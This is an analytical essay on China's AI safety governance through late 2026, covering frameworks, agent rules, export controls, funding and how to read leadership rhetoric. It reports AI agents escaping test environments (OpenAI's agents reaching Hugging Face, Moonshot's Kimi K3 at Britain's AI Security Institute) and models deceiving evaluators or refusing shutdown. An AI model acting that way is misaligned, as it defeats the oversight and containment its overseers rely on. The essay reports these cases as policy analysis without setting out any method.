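The same month, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI summit in France (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). They presented it as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest called its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China (*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

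*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers in October 2025, found that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its members already worked at Tsinghua University, state research institutes and similar places. According to the article, the association was designed this way because a single new agency would have forced the government to choose among institutions that all claimed the expertise. Some members test AI systems for dangerous properties, but they could do so without the association. The lack of a Chinese website suggests that the association was mainly meant for foreigners, at least at first.

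In April 2025 Xi asked for a system of monitoring, warning and emergency response. On 22 September TC260, the national standards committee that wrote the 2024 safety framework, published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes them in detail. Under the guidelines, an AI service provider should set up a response team, hold drills, monitor its models' inputs and outputs, and grade any incident on a four-level scale. It should then contain the problem, by suspending the service or retraining the model if necessary, and report significant incidents to regulators.

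The guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks or tampering, and cyberattacks on AI systems. They give large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most serious level, and put a mass leak of sensitive personal data one level below. Concordia AI found only brief references to attacks carried out with AI, and none to loss of control. A company whose AI system copied itself onto someone else's servers would probably have to report it as a cyberattack or a data leak. Even so, response teams and reporting channels built for leaks could be useful in less familiar emergencies like this one.

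The guidelines are advisory, but separate measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Companies don't have to tell the public, according to the newsletter *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* by Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Outsiders therefore have no good way to find out how often companies use these procedures.

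In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. It is in the chapter on support and promotion and, as Concordia AI points out, creates no new obligations for developers. It may still give ministries legal grounds for new rules, but its general wording is a weak basis for strict ones.

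### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The versions are not binding, but they cover extreme risks and are the best evidence of what Chinese specialists think regulators should prepare for.

Version 2.0 came out in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with contributions from research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it covers nearly thirty risks, including that terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons through AI. It proposes that developers leave sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. To keep people in control of AI systems, it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click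 control" for extreme situations.

Sheehan and Singer also call the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it without supervision. The framework warns that this makes it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but the only remedy it proposes is for developers to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

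The framework matters mainly as a source of later standards. TC260 published version 1.0 in September 2024, and four months later drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025 some of these were in force, and they dealt with labelling AI-generated content. The framework has therefore begun to shape binding rules, starting with those on content. Sheehan and Singer say that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. It is also much easier for an inspector to check labels than to test whether a model would shut down when ordered to.

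TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, describes it as an update to the risk classification and countermeasures. The most detailed account of its contents is a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*. Version 3.0 separates out the risks of robots and of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Under the framework, operators should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, have a person approve high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when it is no longer used. The framework also discusses cases in which models deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down.

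The listed risks also include illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the limits that carbon targets place on AI. Supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls are classed among AI's "inherent" risks. Xi had used the same adjective in Shanghai two months earlier, and in DigiChina's forum Rebecca Arcesati read it as a possible sign that he was worried about safety flaws in the design of models. If the official category of inherent risk includes a shortage of American chips, Xi's use of the word is weaker evidence of that worry than it seems.

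### Rules for AI agents

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, and users must keep the final decision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says the authorities have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the world's first such standard.

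This is the most direct regulatory response to loss of control so far. Its force depends on the standard, because the policy itself directs developers to improve but doesn't specify how much improvement is enough.

| Measure | Date | Whom it binds | Risks it deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Government bodies | AI as one risk among many |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Nobody | Content, jobs and privacy; also weapons and loss of control |
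| Emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Nobody directly; written for AI service providers | Content, data and cyberattacks |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | The state, in general terms | None in particular |
| Policy on agents | May 2026 | Developers, loosely until the standard is ready | Loss of control, tampering and software flaws |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Nobody | As in 2.0, with more on agents and robots |
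| Export registration | October 2026 | Exporters of 40 listed technologies, 23 of them in AI | Misuse abroad, data security and loss of technology |

### Whether the speeches came first

If Xi's language about AI risk worked as an instruction, measures should follow his speeches and resemble them. The emergency-response guidelines fit this pattern best. They came five months after he asked for such a system, and they divide the work into much the same steps as he did. But the emergency plan had included AI before he spoke, so he may have been endorsing something officials were already preparing.

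The frameworks fit this pattern less well, because a new version comes out at the same event each September regardless of what the leaders have said that year. The notice for version 3.0 credits the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal from 2023, and does not mention Xi's speech in Shanghai.

The policy on agents came two months before that speech but after his January remark to the Politburo about "technology out of control". That remark was not yet public, but the agencies may have received the text. They could equally have taken the idea from TC260, whose frameworks had covered loss of control since 2024.

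Discussion of export controls also began before the Shanghai speech. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reported that officials led by the Ministry of Commerce had been meeting privately since June, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) were among the companies involved. The options at that stage ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

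Events abroad explain some of the timing at least as well as the speeches do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, an American site that hosts AI models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that bypass such environments and attack outside systems, which nearly describes the July incident. Tse told the news agency AFP that recent incidents and jumps in capability had moved AI up Beijing's list of priorities (*AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Hürriyet Daily News).

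Regulators usually used the language of AI risk before Xi did, and a foreign incident could prompt them to act within weeks. His speeches may still have made it safer for officials to spend time on the subject, but comparing dates would not reveal that effect.

### Money for safety and money for development

There seems to be no published figure for what the Chinese state spends on AI safety. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* partly explains why. The largest organizations in the field are state bodies or have state backing, and all of them do other work besides safety, so their safety spending is part of a larger budget. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a large think tank under the industry ministry, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also trains its own models.

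Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to an exception. It has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on advanced AI safety. Its head, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. But the laboratory also develops a family of AI models, and TC260 has few positions.

Research grants leave the same gap. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, once reported Concordia AI's finding that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research, although a new grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI had just appeared. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a March 2026 call from the National Natural Science Foundation that funded the use of AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing, with fairly modest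 individual grants. In June the office of the national science and technology project on AI opened its first public call for applications, according to the news site ScienceNet, but it is not known how much of the project's funding will go to safety.

Concordia AI discussed AI safety funding in a brief on 15 October 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported Concordia AI's count of papers on the safety of advanced AI, which rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, and noted that figures for funding aimed at independent researchers were lacking. The growth shows that someone is paying for the work, mostly at universities. However, the figures cover only two single months, and AI research of every kind was growing.

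Private donors do not fill the gap. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and most of the Chinese money came from companies and went to established causes such as health and education. Chinese law puts charity under the Party's leadership, and a 2016 law makes it hard for foreign foundations to fund work in China. ChinaTalk says that independent safety work in China has "basically no money", and estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety.

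Spending on development is far more visible, though the public figures are also incomplete. Leia Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that over about eighteen months the state launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. Alibaba pledged US$53 billion over three years in early 2025, and the phone maker Xiaomi promised more than 60 billion yuan (about US$8.7 billion) over three years in March 2026, as Colville notes in *AI Safety & Xi Jinping Thought*. The "AI+" programme, the government's plan to spread AI through the economy, society and public administration, has no published spending total either. Much of its cost would fall on local governments and companies that are buying software anyway.

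These figures are too rough to calculate a ratio of safety to development spending. If safety work received 1 per cent of 200 billion yuan, that would be 2 billion yuan (about US$290 million), which is within the range ChinaTalk gives for a year of Western philanthropy. Nobody outside the government could rule out spending at that level. But the leadership usually announces the money when it wants officials to notice a priority, as it did for the debt swaps, and it has announced none for AI safety.

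### The signs of a campaign

Campaigns usually come with a leading group, targets, inspectors, penalties and a budget. The public record doesn't clearly show any of these for extreme AI risks. The Cyberspace Administration guides the frameworks, the Ministry of Commerce runs the export controls, and three agencies share the policy on agents. China has announced no group above them that deals only with AI safety. Provincial governors don't have to report how many models in their provinces passed a test for loss of control.

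Inspection is the least clear sign. Chinese companies undergo security assessments and outside testing, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside them, a measure the American developer Anthropic has advocated. No official is known to have lost his post, and no company is known to have paid a fine, over a danger of this kind.

AI risk may not lead to a campaign. Zhou argues that campaigns compensate for failed routines, but routines for advanced AI barely exist yet. Local officials could not close a dangerous model as they close a polluting workshop, because only a few laboratories build such models and few inspectors could recognize one. A mandatory standard with competent testers would be more useful than a leading group, and the authorities have started work on the standard.

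### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 AI technologies among them, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

For large models, the draft requires a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

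- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.
- It is at a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition. The largest had used about a fifth of the required computing power, and only four models met the second condition, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The third condition could apply to many more, because rankings differ and the draft does not specify which to use.

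The export bans come closer to the dangers that safety researchers worry about. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the prohibited items include AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments and copying itself. But an export ban does not stop a Chinese company from building such a system or using it in China, where it would be just as able to escape.

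The ministry explained the controls in the leadership's language. Its spokesperson said they would "solidify the security baseline" and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). "Security baseline" is probably another translation of the "safety bottom line" that Xi mentioned in July, and the foreign ministry had used similar words in September.

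Other motives are at least as plausible, and worry about losing China's industrial lead could alone explain most of the draft. ChinaTalk sorts the controls into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and puts the controls on large models, chip design and computing clusters in the first group. Transferring a technology to a foreign owner is one of the triggers for registration. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. The draft also lists some solar and biomedical technologies.

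How much the controls would cost Chinese companies depends on how a model leaves the country. Take a developer with a new model of 3 trillion parameters:

| What the developer does | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users as a model service, without handing over the technology | Outside the controls in many cases |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | "Automatic" licence for open-source technology |
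| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may get an automatic licence |
| Licenses the weights to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

The model would be equally dangerous whether its weights were published or licensed to one company. Publishing them gives up more control, yet it would have the easier procedure. That fits the goal of keeping Chinese open models popular while preventing private sales of technology much better than the goal of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. The exemption might be narrower in practice, since the ministries have not yet said how much review an automatic licence would involve.

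The only part of the announcement that took effect immediately requires exporters of any of the 40 technologies to register with the Ministry of Commerce first, even if the export had already begun. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. Comments on the rest closed on 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it was unsettled which technologies were covered and which activities companies had to register.

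### Open weights and the companies' own precautions

Beijing has strong reasons not to restrict open-weight release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, open release wins goodwill abroad, helps start-ups attract investors and talent, and spares companies with few advanced chips from running their models for every user themselves. About 70 per cent of the adapted models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Any limit would sacrifice some of these benefits, so it would be good evidence that the leadership took the risk seriously.

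It had made no such choice by late November 2026. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce "tiered governance", presumably with stricter rules for more dangerous models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China believes a major security incident could change the government's mind. Some Chinese specialists already favour "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models. A group that included the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek suggested this in *Science* in 2025, noting that Chinese rules exempt the open release of models.

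So far, companies have gone further than the rules. In August 2026 Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI*, 2026). Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The delay gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers have the model, but it hurts Z.ai's business, which depends on open releases for attention. It is not publicly known whether a regulator asked for the delay.

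Z.ai also argued that the model would help defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and published a list. It later took the list down and said it would report future findings through state databases. China regulates how companies disclose such flaws, so Z.ai's apparent openness about safety lasted only as long as the authorities accepted it.

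Other developers took smaller steps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, and in late October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for cyberattacks. ByteDance set up a safety department and expanded its testing. According to Colville, many Chinese laboratories still withhold the details of their internal safety tests, so it is hard to tell how much the precautions change. American laboratories disclosed several escapes by their agents in 2026. The Chinese technical papers Colville read reported aggressive behaviour inside test systems but no escape from a properly secured one, which may reflect safer practice, weaker agents or unreported escapes.

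### The general AI law

China has no general law on AI. Academics have written several drafts, but none has official standing. A 2025 update to one expert draft added protection for whistleblowers. In April 2026 a third group wrote an "AI Basic Law", which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes as a short statement of principles to anchor more specific rules.

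After the legislature changed how its plans referred to AI, some observers thought it had shelved the law. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one of the drafts, disagreed in essays for the *People's Daily* and the *Legal Daily*. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she argued that legislators were turning to a more flexible approach of adding AI provisions to existing laws, such as the road safety law. The new article in the Cybersecurity Law fits her account, but it also shows the weakness of this approach. Legislators can add AI to one law after another without ever deciding what a company must do before it releases a dangerous model.

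## Is bottom-line language about AI ritual or tail-risk reasoning?

Few binding rules have followed the leadership's warnings about AI. One explanation is that the warnings are a ritual, and officials use the expected words about risk and carry on as before. Another is that the leadership has begun to reason about tail risk, deciding how much to spend or forgo now because of an unlikely but very large loss, and that the rules are still to come. The speeches would be much the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires looking at what officials do.

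### What tail-risk reasoning would produce

A government that took an unlikely disaster seriously would describe it in enough detail for officials to plan for it. It would set thresholds so that specific warning signs led to specific actions without a long argument, and it would hold drills. It would also give something up before anything had gone wrong, for example by making developers wait for test results before releasing a model.

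Multiplying the chance of a loss by its size gives a rough limit on that cost. Suppose AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss of 10 trillion yuan, about the size of the local-debt package of 2024. The average loss is then 10 billion yuan a year. A risk-neutral planner, who treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to its average, would pay up to 10 billion yuan a year to remove the risk, or up to 5 billion to halve it. Most governments would probably pay more, because one enormous loss is harder to recover from than many small ones with the same total.

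The cost can fall outside any budget. If a month of compulsory testing before each release cost developers 3 billion yuan a year in lost business, the testing would be worthwhile as long as it removed at least 30 per cent of the risk. But this depends on the probability, which nobody knows. At 1 in 100,000, the planner would pay no more than 100 million yuan a year.

One Party School version of bottom-line thinking ignores the unknown probability of an AI catastrophe. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, asked how China could avoid an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In his worst case, an AI breaks free of human control, and values, science and social order collapse together. He wants planners to treat this as certain to happen rather than as a small statistical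 chance.

His proposals are specific. Dangerous systems would have a cut-off switch separate from their software. Models that can write code by themselves would undergo a monthly audit, and robot owners would pay a deposit proportional to the damage their robots could do. Cities that rely on AI would keep a simple offline system to maintain water and power.

This approach lets officials prepare without waiting for scientists to agree on the odds, but they can't use it to decide how much to spend. If a loss of 10 trillion yuan is certain, almost any expense below that is justified, and the same is true of every other worst case, from floods to bank failures. A leadership could therefore seriously apply bottom-line thinking to AI without weighing costs against probabilities.

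Chinese scholars also disagree about comparing AI to nuclear technology. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warned that the comparison hides differences in how the two technologies work and do harm. They also thought it encouraged a Cold War picture of AI in which only the United States and China matter.

### The case for ritual

Nobody seems to have published an outright defence of the view that the AI warnings are only ritual. The view rests on four premises: leaders apply the same phrases to every field, officials have to repeat them, the phrases don't describe any AI scenario, and the resources go to development.

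Leaders use the same phrases about every field. Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET came closest to reading this language as ritual in DigiChina's 2025 forum, a collection of comments on the Politburo's April session. She was most struck by how closely the readout matched earlier messages, even though the technology had changed so much. It did not mention generative AI, large language models or agents. She saw the same continuity in the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, who had made his name in older areas such as computer vision. But she did not call the language empty. She described the readout as a brief glimpse of the Party's thinking and noted that regulators were clearly aware of newer developments.

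An anonymous analyst writing for ChinaTalk drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the choice of the same lecturer. Zheng had previously called AI a double-edged sword, and Gao Wen, who lectured at the 2018 session, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence. The choice was certainly deliberate, since Party staff choose lecturers who will deliver what Xi expects and may have them rehearse three times, but a professor with a long career has usually said enough to support either conclusion.

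Stock phrases are poor evidence that the language is ritual, because officials who were frightened of AI would use the approved vocabulary too. Toner's point about continuity also fits 2025 better than 2026. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's Shanghai speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group called Xi's more prominent treatment of safety a subtle but meaningful change.

The second premise, that officials must repeat the leadership's phrases, is also true, and it makes most of their warnings weak evidence of what they think. But this premise doesn't apply to people who go beyond the approved wording. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a *People's Daily* commentator that superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every respect, could have catastrophic results if its goals differed from human values. In the excerpts published as China Daily's *Superintelligence development*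 (2026), he said it was better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety. The Party's main newspaper thus printed an argument for accepting slower progress now to guard against a possible catastrophe.

The English version gives greater responsibility to countries with advanced AI. The original in People's Daily (2026) refers to *developed* countries with advanced technology, a group in which China does not usually include itself. Chinese readers could have taken the advice as meant mainly for Americans.

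Xi has not publicly described an AI disaster. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI observed in the 2025 forum that he had named no particular technology or concrete scenario. But the third premise is wrong about the regulators. According to a Reuters report carried by Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, the 2024 safety framework warned that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then said the aim was to protect human survival.

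A policy document can name a scenario before the people behind it have decided whether they believe in it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asked people involved in the 2025 framework why it gave safety more attention. As he recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, they told him that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. They took the possibility seriously enough to write it down, which is more than ritual requires, but they were far from having a plan.

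The best evidence for the ritual reading is the fourth premise, that development receives the resources. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the "AI+" programme aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Nothing comparable exists for safety testing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that developers coordinate to slow down the most advanced AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed such calls as "fearmongering", according to *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in Mint.

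A planner worried about extreme risks might still have refused. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports to China, so Beijing had reason to see a slowdown on his terms as a way to preserve America's lead. Chinese researchers told the Journal that they were months or more behind American laboratories. If Chinese models accounted for a tenth of the danger in the earlier example, stopping all of them would be worth at most 1 billion yuan a year, far less than it would cost.

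This defence does not explain why cheaper precautions are missing. Chinese law does not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which relied on the New York Times. Sheehan suggested, in what he called a half-baked idea, that Chinese officials worry less about this risk than Americans because they do not expect attacks by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, disagreed. He thought Beijing had assumed that AI added little to existing means of making such weapons, and that this assumption might be changing.

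Beijing does restrict its AI companies to prevent other dangers from AI. Developers must get approval before releasing a model to the public, and The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes Chinese companies as having to comply with more regulations than their foreign competitors. Gewirtz pointed out that regulators have also stopped laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted, because relying on those chips would give Washington leverage. The leadership is therefore willing to give up some progress in AI for security, but so far it has done so mainly to avoid losing political control or depending on the United States.

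### Routine phrases that moved officials

Officials may act on a phrase even if it is routine. "AI+" copies the "Internet Plus" slogan of the mid-2010s, yet it came with adoption targets, and local officials have incentives to build computing centres and show that people in their area use AI. The leadership set no targets for the risk phrases, though their being stock phrases did not prevent it from doing so.

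The Politburo's study sessions provide two more examples. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its policy on blockchain, a technology for keeping shared digital records. The ministry may have wanted such a policy anyway, but the quotation gave it Xi's authority. A July 2023 session covered the dull-sounding "governance of military affairs", and by the end of that year the leadership had removed nine generals. ChinaTalk's analyst connects the two events, although investigations may have begun before the session.

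New wording doesn't guarantee action either. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued in the 2025 forum that Xi's phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" was his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety so far, and that it signalled imminent regulation. Wagner and Zhou accepted that the word "unprecedented" was new, but thought the speech reinforced existing policy without changing its direction. They pointed out that ethics guidelines from 2021 had already mentioned similar mechanisms. Standards agencies also had detailed work plans, so it was unclear whether Xi's words would speed up their work.

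Their more cautious forecast has held up better. Advisory guidelines on AI emergencies appeared within five months, but by late November 2026 the authorities had still not finished a mandatory standard for agents. Singer was right that officials would act, but may have been too optimistic about how soon they would issue binding rules.

### Instructions, diplomacy, political control and real fear

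If the warnings are not just ritual, they could be instructions to ministries, messages to foreigners, expressions of concern for the Party's rule, or signs of real worry about extreme harm. Each reading has some support.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in the 2025 forum that Xi uses study sessions to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy, but the instruction he heard was mainly to master chips and software before the United States could isolate China. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China found a clearer instruction on safety in the Shanghai speech, and expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. Officials later drafted a cybercrime law that fits Schaefer's reading well. According to NDTV, it would require AI companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code.

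Lu explained the diplomatic motive. While Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant concern. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China wants foreign governments and customers to trust them, and it can't claim to lead on AI governance while ignoring other countries' fears. Gewirtz's experience supports her account. When the Biden administration first asked to discuss AI safety, Beijing was unenthusiastic. It agreed once it realized that the world expected both countries to lead and that talking had little downside.

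The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, takes China's diplomatic statements as a sign of willingness to cooperate. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these statements. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

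Every official statement that MIRI quotes comes from an international conference, a diplomatic meeting or a foreign ministry document. These statements are good evidence that China is willing to talk about AI risk, but diplomats would say much the same whether or not their leaders were worried. Xi's January warning to the Politburo about "technology out of control" is better evidence of worry, because it was kept out of print for four months, which is unlikely if he meant only to impress foreigners.

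Concern for political control has the most detailed support. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. Lianhe Zaobao listed his six risks in order:

- threats to political security, through faked videos, rumours and automated accounts
- more powerful cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of data
- American restrictions on technology
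- disruption of the way society is governed
- changes in warfare

None of the six headings is loss of control. In *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, carried by The Business Times, Bloomberg judged that Chen saw the risks mainly as matters of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. A security minister's job is to think about enemies, so his list may not represent the whole leadership. Lee nevertheless finds the same priority more widely. She describes the main Chinese debate as one between control and speed, and asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

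The four signs of tail-risk reasoning are easier to find here than anywhere else in Chinese AI policy. Chen named a scenario in which a convincing fake of a senior leader spreads quickly and causes unrest. The 2025 emergency guidelines set grades and drills for such incidents. The government also makes developers bear the cost of approval before release. Gewirtz said that Xi's Party had "the most catastrophic worst-case scenario planning mentality" of any regime he could think of. The Party may well reason about AI this way, with losing power as the catastrophe.

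Most of the evidence of real worry about extreme harm to people in general comes from regulators and scientists. The Greek news site Enikos reported that Wagner told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. He pointed to the third version of the safety framework, which includes the possibility that an AI could learn to improve itself. At a meeting in London in April 2026, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Western colleagues in signing a warning that groups with limited technical skill might be able to use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

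Foreign policy specialists have raised similar concerns. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarized several essays from May 2026. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted China and the United States to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported cooperation on loss of control, but objected to using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. The essays appeared around the time of a visit by President Trump, so the writers may also have been encouraging a dialogue that Beijing already wanted.

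Other experts are less alarmed. In a China Daily interview, *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering described large models as essentially statistical systems that lack genuine perception. So a person can insist on human control without believing that today's AI is close to escaping it.

Xi's own view remains unclear. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies could not tell from the Shanghai speech whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power as machines make more of the decisions. Lu left open whether the new emphasis on safety was strategic or opportunistic, and whether action would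 follow.

### Why several readings can be true together

The four readings are compatible. A standard requiring developers to block an AI agent's unauthorized actions would carry out an instruction from Xi, give diplomats something to show abroad, reduce leaks of state secrets, and make loss of control less likely. Officials could support it for any of these reasons, so we could not tell from its adoption which mattered most.

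The readings are easier to tell apart when a measure serves one goal at the expense of another. Suppose a Chinese laboratory found that its model deceived its testers. Publishing the result would help other laboratories check for the same fault, but it might embarrass the authorities and frighten customers. A government mainly concerned with extreme harm would want the result published, or at least shared with other developers, while one mainly concerned with political control might prefer silence. Only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported any safety results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited by NDTV. That suggests a preference for silence, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep bad results private.

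### What each reading predicts

| Reading | Prediction | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual | Xi's wording on AI risk hardly changes | Unmet: he added "loss of control" in 2026 |
| Ritual | Official documents describe no AI disaster | Unmet: the safety frameworks do |
| Ritual | The state gives up no growth because of extreme risks | Met so far |
| Instruction to ministries | Measures resembling Xi's wording follow | Met: emergency guidelines, policy on agents |
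| Instruction to ministries | Companies face binding duties on loss of control | Unmet: the agent standard is unfinished |
| Message to foreigners | Xi warns of loss of control only before foreign audiences | Unmet: he told the Politburo in January |
| Message to foreigners | China agrees to talks on AI risk | Met |
| Political control | The security minister puts threats to Party rule first | Met |
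| Political control | Rules on content bind before rules on extreme risks | Met |
| Worry about extreme harm | Official documents name a scenario | Met |
| Worry about extreme harm | Regulators set a danger threshold at which developers must stop | Unmet in published rules |
| Worry about extreme harm | Officials rehearse a loss of control | Unknown |
| Worry about extreme harm | The state accepts slower development for safety | Unmet |

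A prediction is useful only if the other readings predict something different. China's agreement to talks could reflect diplomacy or real fear. Binding rules on content fit the political reading, but they might also have come first because they are easier to enforce. The wish to keep technology in China explains most of the draft export controls, though they could also count as a sacrifice for safety.

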